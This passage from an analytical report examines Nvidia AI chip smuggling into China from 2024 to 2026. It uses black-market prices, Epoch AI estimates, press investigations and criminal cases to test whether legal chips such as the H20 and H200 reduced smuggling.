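Press investigations give a better idea of its scale. *The Wall Street Journal* found about 70 sellers advertising controlled chips in mid-2024 and verified 25 of them. One start-up founder guessed that there were more than 100,000 H100s in China. The Information's *Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling to China Becomes an Industry* describes a $120 million order from an electrical appliance company in eastern China for 300 servers with eight H100s each. *The New York Times* found another order worth $103 million. In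 2023, reporters had mostly found sales of a few dozen chips at a time.

Documented cases cover only a small part of the estimate. The diverted shipments that C4ADS traced over three years were worth $13.4 million, enough to buy about 270 H100s at the price in the appliance company's order. A US indictment described by Fortune (2025) alleges that one ring shipped 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025. The H20 was legally available throughout that period. The A100 has half the H20's memory bandwidth but does arithmetic twice as fast, so its buyers may have wanted the faster arithmetic.

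### Prices fell as smuggling grew

Chinese prices for a server with eight H100s peaked after the October 2023 rule and then fell for most of a year. The table combines figures from two TrendForce articles, *Rumored Sharp Drop in H100 Server Black Market Prices in China* (2024) and *China Bypasses Restrictions to Acquire NVIDIA Chips* (2024). The premium is relative to the April 2024 official price of $280,000 to $300,000, and the conversions use 7.24 yuan to the dollar.

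| When | Price in yuan | Price in dollars | Black-market premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak after October 2023 | 3.2 million | $442,000 | 47–58% |
| April 2024 | 2.7–2.8 million | $373,000–387,000 | 24–38% |
| September 2024 | 2.5 million | $345,000 | 15–23% |

Other reports support this. Grunewald and Fist found a median price of 1.3 times the manufacturer's list price, with delivery in weeks. In 2023, vendors in Shenzhen had been asking double the usual price for an A100.

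The premium fell while volume rose, which means that supply grew. The potential profits help explain this growth. Grunewald and Fist calculate that smugglers would make about $900 million a year before costs if they sold 100,000 chips a year at 1.3 times the list price. By comparison, the Bureau of Industry and Security spent $55 million on all its export enforcement in 2024.

It is harder to tell what happened to demand. The high prices just after October 2023 could have come from the loss of legal chips or from the wider licence requirements in the same rule. The April 2024 price drop coincided with the H20's arrival, which fits the pressure-valve hypothesis, but H20 deliveries had only just begun. Industry sources gave a Taiwanese newspaper a more convincing explanation, that dealers who had hoarded H100s were selling them before the newer H200 came out. Prices had fallen further by September,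 when H20s were arriving in quantity. The H20 could have contributed to that fall by satisfying some buyers, though the *Financial Times*'s sources attributed it to easier supply.

Renting chips in China was also cheap. In September 2024 the *Financial Times* found four small Chinese cloud companies charging about $6 an hour for a server with eight A100s, while American companies charged about $10. *Nvidia's AI GPUs are cheaper to rent in China*, from Tom's Hardware, attributes the low prices to abundant supply. The prices are weak evidence of recent smuggling, because China had legally imported tens of thousands of A100s before October 2022.

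H100 rents are better evidence, because Nvidia always needed a licence to sell that chip to China. KrASIA's *Nvidia GPU rentals drop sharply, but experts say no cause for panic*, apparently written in late 2024, reports that rents fell from between 120,000 and 180,000 yuan a month to about 75,000 ($10,500). KrASIA gives these rents per card, but at the lower rate a $50,000 chip would earn back its price in five months, so they almost certainly refer to eight-card servers. Renting one H100 would then have cost about $1.80 an hour, down from between $2.90 and $4.30. Chinese companies that wanted H100s were not facing a severe shortage by then.

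### What a dollar bought

The value of the H20 as a substitute depends on its price as well as its speed. Prices should be compared between complete servers, which include processors, networking and other parts as well as the AI chips. The appliance company's order came to $50,000 per H100, including a share of the server. Chips without the rest of the server cost far less. In January 2025 a buyer ordered 2,400 H100s and H200s from Lenovo, mounted on circuit boards, for $55.6 million, according to court documents cited by The Wire China. That is about $23,000 a chip. The smuggled chip is 2.4 times as expensive as the H20 when complete servers are compared, but would look 3.6 times as expensive if the $50,000 were compared with the price of a bare H20 card.

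The table uses 1.2 million yuan for the H20, the middle of the May 2024 price range. It uses 2 million yuan for the H800, which is what a server cost when the chip came out in 2023, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Readying H20 AI GPU for Chinese Market*. Both conversions use the May 2024 exchange rate.

| Server with eight chips | Price | Cost per trillion 16-bit operations per second | Cost per terabyte per second of memory bandwidth |
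|---|---|---|---|
| H20 (legal, 2024) | $166,000 | $140 | $5,200 |
| H100 (smuggled, 2024) | $400,000 | $51 | $14,900 |
| H800 (legal, 2023) | $276,000 | $35 | $10,300 |

The smuggled H100 provided 2.8 times as much arithmetic per dollar as the H20, but the H20 provided 2.9 times as much memory bandwidth per dollar. The smuggled chip was therefore better value for training, and the H20 was better value for generating text, even before accounting for the risk of fraud and the lack of a warranty on a smuggled chip.

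Grunewald and Fist's assumptions about practical performance narrow the first gap but don't close it. If an H100 does the work of 4.5 H20s in training, a smuggled H100 server that cost $400,000 is worth up to $740,000 to a company that would otherwise train on H20s. To a company that only generates text and is limited by memory bandwidth, the same server is worth about $139,000, which is roughly half of what it cost through official channels and too little for a smuggler to make a profit.

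Replacing the H20 with the H800 changes the result for training. The H800's training performance was 10 to 30% lower than the H100's, so an H100 server was worth $307,000 to $394,000 to a company that could buy H800s at the launch price. A smuggled H100 server priced at $400,000 would have cost more than it was worth, even at the top of that range. If the server was worth only $307,000, a smuggler who had paid $280,000 to $300,000 for it would have had almost no margin to cover other costs and risk. Banning the H800 raised the lowest price of legal Nvidia arithmetic from $35 to $140 per unit, well above the price on a smuggled H100.

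These prices come from different years and a handful of sellers, and in 2023 many customers had to wait for their H800s. *MegaScale-Infer* (2025), a paper on running large AI models efficiently, provides a partial check. At its relative prices, the H20 has 3.4 times the memory bandwidth of the H800 per dollar, while the H800 has 2.3 times the arithmetic of the H20 per dollar. The paper has an H800 costing 2.9 times as much as an H20, compared with 1.7 times in the table above. If both sets of prices are accurate, the H800 became more expensive relative to the H20 after the ban, as expected if buyers still wanted its arithmetic but could no longer import the chip.

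### Why a million H20s did not stop the smuggling

The events of 2024 contradict the simplest form of the pressure-valve hypothesis, that any popular legal chip keeps smuggling low. Chinese buyers could get H20s in large numbers, at a discount and with a short wait. Yet smuggling grew to many times its 2023 level, even if smugglers brought in only 15,000 chips that year.

A narrower hypothesis, that a legal chip reduces smuggling only for the work it does well, is still consistent with the evidence. It correctly predicts that smuggling would stay low while the H800 was on sale and grow when buyers had only the H20. Grunewald and Fist also attribute the incentive to smuggle to the wider performance gap, and Epoch AI agrees that the October 2023 rule increased that incentive. However, they infer this from the chips' specifications and the timing, as the price comparison above does. No source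 records what Chinese buyers did with their smuggled chips. If buyers mostly used them to answer users' questions, which the H20 does well, that would be evidence against the narrower hypothesis too.

The market may have divided by type of buyer rather than type of work. Large cloud companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance were reluctant to use smuggled chips because of regulatory compliance, while smaller ones worried less. In late 2024 none of the big Chinese cloud services rented out H20s, according to Gupta and colleagues. A start-up that wanted a few chips for inference could not rent H20s from Alibaba, but a small cloud company would rent it A100s or H100s cheaply. Such customers lacked access to the legal chip, so a faster one would have helped them only if someone had offered it to them.

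Chinese chips complicate the comparison further, because the best of them were faster than the H20 for training. Grunewald and Fist estimate that the best banned chip had about seven times the H20's training performance but only two to three times that of the best Chinese chip. If the second ratio describes the Ascend 910B, a 910B server priced at 1.4 million yuan cost about $49 to $73 per unit of arithmetic, close to the smuggled H100's $51. Yet companies kept buying smuggled Nvidia chips. By 2025 only two of the 22 notable models developed entirely in China had used Chinese chips for training, and Grunewald and Fist cite Nvidia's more mature software as one reason. A legal substitute therefore has to work well in practice as well as offer enough computing power for its price, and the H20 had an advantage over Huawei's chip because it runs Nvidia's software.

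Rising output of H100s would probably have increased smuggling in 2024 under any export rules, but the price comparison suggests the increase would have been smaller if the H800 had still been on sale, because training companies would have had little to gain from paying a premium for smuggled chips. It is less clear how much smuggling the H20 prevented. Its customers bought about seven times the median estimate of the number of chips smuggled, so the black market could not have supplied them all. Without the H20, many would have had to use Huawei's chips, rent computing power abroad or run fewer services.

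## April to August 2025: the H20 is blocked and allowed again

In April 2025 the US government blocked the H20, and in July it agreed to allow sales again. These events are the closest thing in the record to an experiment, because they came only three months apart and should have moved the black market in opposite directions. Slow trends such as the AI boom are therefore less likely to explain the results.

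The US government told Nvidia on 9 April that it would need a licence to export the H20 to China, and on 14 April that the requirement would last indefinitely, according to *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, a Reuters story carried by Fidelity. A group arguing for restrictions wrote that Tencent had installed H20s in a facility for training a large model, and that this very likely broke an existing US rule on chips for supercomputers.

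On 14 July, Nvidia announced that it had won approval to sell the chip again, Fortune (2025) reported. It did not yet have any licences, but wrote that it was applying for them and that the US government had promised to grant them. The first arrived in early August, after Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue, according to a Bloomberg story in Advisor Perspectives (2025). By then Chinese authorities had begun advising companies not to buy the H20.

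In the second half of July, Chinese companies expected to be able to buy H20s, but NVIDIA's *Form 8-K* (2025) reports no H20 sales to customers based in China in the quarter that ended on 27 July.

### A billion dollars of restricted chips

On 24 July the *Financial Times* published *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* (Wu and Olcott, 2025), an investigation into the black market during the block. Wu and Olcott estimated from dozens of sales contracts, company filings and interviews that Chinese distributors had sold more than $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips in three months. The sales included H100s and H200s, but buyers most wanted the B200, from the newer Blackwell generation. Distributors sold it in racks of eight, ready to plug into a data centre.

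A rack of B200s cost more than 4 million yuan in mid-May, when the chips first reached China in large quantities. By late July the price was 3 to 3.5 million yuan ($419,000 to $489,000), about 50% above the average US price for similar products. If the US price was the same in mid-May, the black-market premium at that time was at least 70 to 100%.

One of the largest sellers was a company in Anhui province whose name translates as "Gate of the Era". Wu and Olcott estimate that it and its affiliates sold almost $400 million of these products, and report that it received at least two shipments of a few hundred racks each. At the prices above, $400 million would buy roughly 700 to 950 racks, which is consistent with those shipments. Supplies were plentiful, and one distributor compared the trade to a seafood market.

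As in 2024, compliance concerns kept the largest Chinese AI companies from buying smuggled chips, so Alibaba and Tencent, which had been buying H20s, could not simply switch to smuggled B200s. Independent data centre operators became key buyers and rented out the computing power. Smaller firms in technology, finance and health care also bought racks, as did companies on the Entity List. If the block pushed Alibaba's and Tencent's demand onto the black market, it must have done so mainly through rented capacity, and no source records who rented it.

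The B200 was also much better value than earlier smuggled chips. The table uses the H20's May 2024 price and the lower of the B200's two speeds, and converts the B200's price at 7.16 yuan to the dollar.

| Server with eight chips | Price | Cost per trillion 16-bit operations per second | Cost per terabyte per second of memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 (legal, May 2024) | $166,000 | $140 | $5,200 |
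| B200 (smuggled, mid-May 2025) | over $559,000 | over $31 | over $8,700 |
| B200 (smuggled, late July 2025) | $419,000–489,000 | $23–27 | $6,500–7,600 |

In 2024, a smuggled H100 server cost almost three times as much per unit of memory bandwidth as an H20 server. By July 2025, a smuggled B200 server cost only about 25 to 50% more than an H20 server by the same measure. Smuggled servers were now a more affordable alternative to the H20, even for a company that only generated text, if it was willing to accept the risk and do without support. The B200 would probably have increased smuggling even if the H20 had stayed on sale.

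The documented smuggling supplied about as much arithmetic capacity as a typical quarter of H20 imports before the block, but only about an eighth of the memory bandwidth, far too little to replace the H20 for generating text. China had imported almost $18 billion of H20s over roughly five quarters. Epoch AI converts these to about 220,000 H100-equivalents, a measure of computing power based here on dense 8-bit arithmetic. That averages 44,000 a quarter. On the same basis, Epoch AI converts the billion dollars of smuggled sales to about 24,000 chips and 44,000 H100-equivalents, assuming that 55% were B200s.

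### Applying the price-and-quantity test

The pressure-valve hypothesis predicts that blocking a legal chip raises both the price and the quantity of smuggled ones. Neither prediction can be tested for the April block. B200s did not reach China in large quantities until a month after the block, so there is no earlier price for comparison, and Wu and Olcott give no sales total for the three months before it.

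During the block, the price of a B200 rack fell by at least 12%, and perhaps by more than 25%, while new shipments kept arriving. The simplest explanation is that supply grew. Demand may have risen too, but if it did, supply grew enough to lower the price despite that.

If the hypothesis is right, both the price and quantity of smuggled chips should have fallen in July. Several distributors told Wu and Olcott that black-market sales of restricted chips "dropped noticeably" after the US government relaxed the H20 ban, but none gave a figure. One said people were weighing their options now that the H20 was available again, but expected there would always be demand for the most advanced chips.

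The price evidence for July is weaker. The investigation gives one price for mid-May and another for late July, so the whole fall could have happened before the reversal. Apart from weaker demand, the main possible reason for the drop in sales is a smaller supply, perhaps because Malaysia introduced stricter export controls on AI chips in July. But a smaller supply should have pushed prices up, and no one reported an increase. The AI boom also makes the drop in sales harder to explain without the H20.

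The distributors' account is therefore the best direct evidence so far that some buyers of smuggled chips saw the H20 as a substitute. It is also evidence that the H20 and smuggled chips are not complements, at least in the short term, because if they were, smuggled chips would have sold better after the announcement. A complementary effect might take longer to appear, since companies would first have to install their H20s.

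However, the drop came within ten days of an announcement and before Nvidia had delivered any chips. A buyer about to spend $450,000 on a rack has good reason to wait a few weeks to see what the legal alternative costs. Some of these buyers might then have bought H20s, and others might have gone back to the smugglers. The drop shows that the H20 mattered to their decision, but it is weak evidence of the displacement rate, which depends on what they eventually bought.

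### Deadlines, a new chip and a new seller

A US criminal case shows how difficult it is to isolate the effect of the April block. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that many of them were sent on to China. Prosecutors allege that servers worth at least $510 million were bound for China between late April and mid-May 2025. The defendants include a co-founder of the American server maker Supermicro. The charges are unproven, and prosecutors have not accused Supermicro itself.

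The rush to ship servers started before the H20 block. Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers to China*, quotes a message that the co-founder allegedly sent in January: "We need to speed these up before May 13!" A separate set of US export restrictions was due to start that day. Spread evenly over two years, $2.5 billion comes to about $100 million a month, but $510 million of servers were sent in a few weeks just after the H20 block. That burst may have had more to do with the May deadline than with the block, since it ended around the deadline and many of the servers had probably been ordered before the block.

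Ordinary trade data show a similar surge before the US government blocked the H20. Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, 366% more than a year earlier, as buyers rushed to beat the new US restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware. Its article *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* puts Malaysia's imports of graphics chips at $627 million in February and $1.96 billion in March. Imports for the first four months came to $6.45 billion, more than in the whole of 2024. These figures do not measure smuggling, because many of the chips may have stayed in Malaysian data centres.

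By the summer, US officials were also discussing export controls on Thailand and other Southeast Asian countries, possibly from September. Wu and Olcott report that this contributed to a rush of orders. The expected controls could account for part of the billion dollars in sales, but they don't explain the July drop well, because they were still ahead and buyers still had reason to hurry.

The B200 is probably the most serious confounder. Smugglers began selling it in quantity within weeks of the H20 block, and Chinese buyers would have wanted it under any export rules. The high price in mid-May could also reflect the scarcity of a new product, in which case it would have fallen later without any change in policy.

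Gate of the Era was founded in February, two months before the block, as speculation grew that the US government would stop H20 sales. If its founders started it because they expected a block, the company is an early sign of the hypothesized effect. But they might have planned to sell B200s whether or not the H20 was blocked. We can't determine their motive from company filings, but either way, a large seller was already in place when the legal chip was blocked.

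Some companies had stockpiled extra H20s in early 2025, which reduced their need for smuggled chips during the block. A block that outlasted those stocks might have increased demand for smuggled chips more.

### Estimating the total through 2025

Epoch AI's April 2026 report gives the most detailed estimate of smuggling, with a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025 and a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be roughly a third of China's total computing power and 3% of the world's. Like Grunewald and Fist's estimate for 2024, the estimate comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, but it combines two methods.

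One method tracks chips as they leave the legal supply chain. It starts with a database of allegations from indictments and press investigations, which cover about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for almost 90% of these. The larger is the Supermicro case, at about 141,000. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia found about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. It is unclear how many of the remaining 50,000 went to China, if any, so the model allows for any number from zero to all of them.

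The model then reduces the total to account for false or exaggerated allegations and increases it to account for undetected smuggling. The second adjustment matters far more. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists detect about 25% of diverted computing power, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The main text gives a 90% range of 10% to 80% for this rate, but a footnote gives the upper end as 60%. With the same allegations, a detection rate of 10% implies eight times as much smuggling as a rate of 80%. This method gives a median estimate of about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

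The other method estimates sales inside China from the number of sellers and their volumes, as Grunewald and Fist did, and uses most of their ranges. For 2025 it widens the range for the number of sellers to 20–200, because fewer reports that year counted them. It then adds chips that users import without a dealer, which it puts at 18% of the total. The median is about 700,000.

The results overlap, but this gives each only limited support, because both ranges are very wide and some of the same chips may appear in the evidence for each. Epoch AI takes a weighted average of the two, giving more weight to the diversion method. The table shows its medians for each year, with 90% intervals in brackets.

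| | 2024 | 2025 | Ratio of medians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled chips | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 1.7 |
| H100-equivalents | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) | 3.0 |
| H100-equivalents per chip | 0.94 | 1.71 | 1.8 |

Smuggled computing power tripled between 2024 and 2025 by these medians. Faster chips account for more than half of that growth in proportional terms. The number of chips grew by a factor of only 1.7, and even that increase is uncertain because the intervals for the two years overlap heavily. Smugglers would have moved on to Blackwell chips in 2025 whether or not the H20 was on sale.

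The model also assumes part of the effect that someone might use it to test. Its resale method normally gives a 95% probability that a seller handles between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. For the months of the block, Epoch AI raised the upper end so that one seller in a hundred could handle 40,000 or more. Outside those months, the equivalent figure is about 17,500 if the distribution is lognormal. Epoch AI made the change to allow for sellers as large as Gate of the Era, so the change is based on the *Financial Times* investigation.

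That is a sensible way to estimate a total, since very large sellers did exist in those months. But the model's estimate of smuggling is higher during the block partly because its designers expected more. The model also uses the same division of the year to spread its 2025 total across quarters. The estimated rise is therefore not independent evidence for the pressure-valve hypothesis. Epoch AI says that changes in export controls drove part of the increase, but the simulation cannot confirm this.

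Chinese customs records provide a partial check on the scale of smuggling, because importing restricted chips is legal in China if the importer pays the tariffs. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises a September 2026 analysis that found China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. This supports an estimate in the billions of dollars, but a two-year total can't show whether smuggling rose during a three-month block.

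### A documented minimum and a modelled total

A tempting shortcut is to compare the sales documented during the block with the estimated level just before it. Epoch AI assigns 33% of its 2024 total to the last quarter of that year:

159,000 × 0.33 ≈ 52,000 H100-equivalents

Sales of smuggled chips during the block came to a billion dollars, or about 44,000 chips. Taken at face value, the numbers suggest that smuggling fell by about 15% after the US government blocked the H20.

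The two figures don't show whether smuggling rose or fell during the block. The 44,000 is a minimum, based on contracts that two journalists saw and deals that their sources described. The 52,000 is an estimate of all smuggling, including undetected sales. Nobody knows what share of the sales the journalists found. If they found half, the true figure for the block was 88,000 H100-equivalents, about 70% above the earlier level. If they found a quarter, it was 176,000, more than three times the earlier level.

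Comparing documented cases from 2024 with those from 2025 avoids this mismatch. The largest orders that reporters found in 2024 were worth little more than $100 million each, whereas in 2025 they documented more than $1 billion of sales in three months. However, some of the 2024 investigations did not try to add up total sales, and the larger figure may partly reflect better access to contracts.

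It is also unsafe to add the Supermicro allegations to the *Financial Times* total, because some of the same servers may be in both. Supermicro made many of the racks that Wu and Olcott traced, and the servers that allegedly went to China in late April and early May would have arrived just as B200s became widely available there. At a 50% premium, $510 million of servers would sell for $765 million. Either the two totals overlap heavily or the journalists missed a large part of the market, and Epoch AI could not determine how much they overlap.

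### Beijing's guidance and the trade in used chips

The July reversal could be fully tested only if Chinese companies started buying H20s again, and Beijing discouraged them. Chinese authorities sent notices to a range of firms advising against the chip, most strongly for government or national security work, according to the Bloomberg story in Advisor Perspectives. In some letters, they asked why a company was buying H20s instead of Chinese chips and whether it had found any security problems. Bloomberg's sources said the notices did not amount to an outright ban. Trivium China's *Beijing pressures firms over Nvidia’s H20 chip* (2025) reports firmer pressure, with China's cyberspace regulator telling more than a dozen technology firms to halt purchases.

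Chinese officials worried that Nvidia's chips could contain location tracking or a remote off switch, which Nvidia denied. They also wanted companies to move to domestic chips. Lennart Heim, then at the research organisation RAND, told Bloomberg that Beijing seemed to be using uncertainty to ensure Huawei could sell all the chips it made, while still letting companies buy H20s to meet the remaining demand.

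In practice, Chinese customers bought almost no H20s. In late August, Nvidia left H20 sales to China out of its forecast, although its finance chief, Colette Kress, said they could reach $5 billion in the coming quarter if geopolitical problems eased, according to Fortune (2025). Sales that quarter were about $50 million, and TrendForce reports that large orders never came.

If the prospect of H20s reduced smuggling in July, their failure to arrive should have increased it again. Epoch AI considers it unclear whether black-market sales recovered. Some demand for restricted chips did continue. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. Participants in the alleged Supermicro scheme were still placing new orders after an audit in August, according to the indictment described by Gerut.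 Neither case shows whether smuggling overall was rising or falling.

There is better evidence of a shift towards used chips. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese firms turn to used Nvidia GPUs following Beijing H20 crackdown*, which draws on a report by the Taiwanese newspaper Digitimes, describes surging demand for second-hand A100s and H100s, which companies were rebuilding into cheap inference systems. This fits the narrower version of the pressure-valve hypothesis, because inference buyers are the ones who should look for other Nvidia chips when they can't get the H20.

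Tom's Hardware also argues that the H20's reduced performance made even old A100s more attractive. That is doubtful for generating text, because the A100 has half the H20's memory bandwidth. Buyers more likely chose used A100s for their availability, price and ability to run the same Nvidia software.

The shift does not necessarily mean that more smuggled chips entered China. Many of the A100s had arrived legally before October 2022, and moving a chip from one Chinese company to another does not add to the country's total computing power. Used H100s were almost certainly smuggled in, but possibly a year or more earlier. Stronger demand for them would increase smuggling only if it raised prices enough to attract new imports, and the report includes no prices.

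## August 2025 to December 2026: H200 licences, China's refusal and rented chips

Chinese companies bought almost no H20s in late 2025. On 8 December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China a better chip, the H200, in exchange for a 25% fee to the government, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra. The same terms applied to AMD's rival chip, the MI325X. The H200 does arithmetic as fast as the H100 and has faster memory than the H20, so it suits both training and inference, which no legal chip had done since the H800. If the pressure-valve hypothesis is right, plentiful H200s should have taken a large share of the smugglers' business.

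Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that only about 40,000 of the chips had entered mainland China by November 2026.

### The January 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the policy into law on 15 January. Officials had previously presumed that they would refuse a licence for such chips. They now decide case by case when a chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 meets both limits, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800, while the B200 exceeds both. The H200's TPP is still more than three times the level at which an exporter needs a licence, so it is not a near-threshold chip and every sale depends on official approval.

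The rule also caps the total TPP of each product exported to China and Macau at half the total shipped to American customers for use in the United States, counting from the product's launch. Exporters must certify that the sales won't delay American orders or use factory capacity needed to make chips for American customers.

The conditions bar military and intelligence users, weapons programmes and organisations on the Entity List from receiving the chips, and the buyer may not let any of them use the chips remotely. The buyer must describe how it screens customers and secures its building. The exporter must give the Bureau a list of intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other places. A cloud company that buys the chips needs the Bureau's agreement to pass on models trained on them to users not named in the application. An independent American laboratory must also carry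 out tests in the United States on samples from every shipment.

The 25% payment is not in the rule. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government seems to be using an import tariff instead. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the United States raised tariffs on chips with the same performance thresholds at the same time. The rule covers only exports from the United States, so a chip made in Taiwan has to enter the United States for testing before it can go to China, and the government can charge the tariff on entry.

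### Legal to export but hard to obtain

Six months later, on 14 July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau, told a congressional committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (AsiaOne, 2026). His statement covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland, according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026).

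The first sizeable deliveries came in the following weeks. Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips by mid-August. The US government had cleared each company to buy up to 100,000.

China's restrictions were now tighter than those of the United States. The Chinese government was approving imports case by case (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). To protect the market for Chinese chips, it wanted companies to keep most of their H200s outside the mainland, and told them they could use Hong Kong.

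US officials still refuse licences by default when a Chinese company wants H200s delivered outside China, for example to Malaysia. But US export law counts Hong Kong as part of China, so the chips can go there under the new policy. That made Hong Kong almost the only location outside the mainland that suited both governments, but Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that the city lacks the power to run them.

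So a chip can be legal to export and still be unavailable to nearly everyone who wants one. The 40,000 H200s in Grunewald's estimate have about a twelfth of the arithmetic capacity that smugglers brought into China in 2025, according to Epoch AI's median estimate. At least half of those H200s went to ByteDance and Tencent, which had reportedly avoided smuggled chips. A university or small data centre operator without an import licence had the same options after January 2026 as before. The H200 policy is therefore a much weaker test of the pressure-valve hypothesis than one would expect from the change in US law, and continued smuggling in 2026 would not be evidence against the hypothesis.

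### Buyers who already had H200s

Some Chinese buyers sought H200s without waiting for permission. Reuters' *How Chinese entities are already using Nvidia’s powerful H200 AI chips* (December 2025), which draws on more than 100 tenders and academic papers, reports that dozens of universities and research institutes had bought the chips or tried to.

The papers and advertisements are the better evidence, because they describe chips that someone already had. A professor in Beijing advertised a laboratory with eight H200s, and researchers at four institutions reported training a model on four. Tenders show only what a buyer wanted. The quantities in them are much larger:

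| Project | H200s sought | Date of tender or filing |
|---|---|---|
| State-run AI institute, Hefei | 8 | June 2025 |
| Air force medical university, Xi'an | 8 | August 2025 |
| County-owned company, Jiangsu | 384 | July 2025 |
| Data centre project for China Unicom, Hubei | 1,024 | October 2025 |
| Computing hub, Urumqi | More than 8,000 | June 2025 |

The Hubei project's budget of 307 million yuan for 128 servers allowed at most 2.4 million yuan (about $340,000) per server. A smuggled H100 server cost about that much in September 2024.

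The January rule excludes some of these organisations, which Reuters presents as likely customers for legal H200s. The air force university is excluded as a military user. Beihang University, which is under US sanctions, was looking to rent H200-level computing power, but the rule forbids sanctioned organisations even remote access. Legal sales can't draw such buyers away from smugglers, however many chips the two governments approve. The same was true of blacklisted laboratories when the A800 was on sale.

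### New cases, older shipments

A series of smuggling cases became public in 2026, but most of the dated evidence concerns chips that moved earlier, so the cases are not good evidence that smuggling rose that year. C4ADS, for example, published its findings on Chinese universities in September 2026, but the contracts it studied run only from July 2025 to 15 January 2026. The H200 rule took effect on that last day, so the contracts can't show whether it changed anything.

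According to C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, the chips in the contracts were often part of large orders covering many products, and regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia products handled many of the deals. The 56 chips cost about $30,000 each on average. Some buyers wanted old models. A state institute bought four A100s, and a maritime university asked for two A800s and ten gaming cards. Those A100s and A800s may have entered China while they were still legal.

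The larger cases are allegations. The table relies on Grunewald's account of them and on the court case against a Supermicro co-founder.

| Case | Became public | When the chips moved | Alleged size | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro co-founder and others | Charges in March 2026 | 2024–2025 | $2.5 billion of servers sold to a Southeast Asian company, many of them sent on to China | Charges unproven |
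| Megaspeed, Singapore | Press reports from October 2025 | Imported 2023 to November 2025 | About 50,000 chips missing at first audit | Megaspeed denies smuggling; Nvidia says it later identified "substantially" all the chips |
| Shipments arranged by a Megaspeed executive | By November 2026 | Not stated | About 240,000 chips worth at least $7.5 billion | Overlap with Megaspeed's purchases unclear |
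| Chief executive of Aperia, Singapore | By October 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Pleaded not guilty |
| Moonshot AI, China | November 2026 | Not stated | Banned servers rented inside China | Moonshot disputes the filings |

Some of these claims are better supported than others. In the Supermicro case, the company that bought the servers was reportedly based in Bangkok. Grunewald points out that the servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, and that Thailand has only a few hundred. That makes it hard to believe they all stayed there.

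The evidence about Megaspeed is more contested. Nvidia said it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them told reporters or officials that they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said the company had "counted every one" of the chips.

*The Information* attributed the figure of 240,000 chips to two people who know the executive. Epoch AI's median estimates for smuggled chips of all kinds are 169,000 for 2024 and 280,000 for 2025, or about 449,000 in total. If the figure is right, this one network moved a little over half that total, and the lower end of Epoch AI's range would be hard to defend. But the figure is second-hand and undated, and some of the same chips may appear in other cases.

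None of the dated cases involves chips that moved after mid-January 2026, but smuggling may have continued. Prosecutors brought the Supermicro charges up to two years after the first shipments, so cases about 2026 may not appear until 2027 or 2028. For now, the best evidence on 2026 comes from prices.

### Black-market prices in 2026

The most sought-after smuggled product in 2026 was a server with eight B300 chips, which are upgraded B200s. Its price rose at least fivefold in a year. The table converts yuan at 7 to the dollar where the source gives no dollar figure.

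| When | Price of a B300 server in China | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Late December 2025 | 4 million yuan ($570,000) | TechNews |
| April 2026 | Almost $1 million | 快科技 |
| June 2026 | More than 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) | 快科技 |
| Early November 2026 | $2.8 million | Downing |
| Late November 2026 | Up to $3.4 million | Ferreira |

The first price comes from chip dealers interviewed by the *Financial Times*. TechNews' *美管制難擋中企強勁需求，輝達 AI 晶片黑市價翻倍* (2026) summarises that report in Chinese. The April and June prices come from 快科技's *对华禁售有钱也能买到* (2026), a Chinese technology post that cites other media and is the weakest of these sources. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) gives the November price of a B300 "rack", almost certainly the same eight-chip server. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026)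 puts the late November price at five to six times the American price.

Servers became more expensive in the United States too. The Chinese post gives an American price of about $400,000 in June, while Ferreira's figures imply at least $570,000 by November. But the black-market premium also rose, from about 50% for B200s in July 2025 to at least 175% for B300s in June 2026 and 400 to 500% in November.

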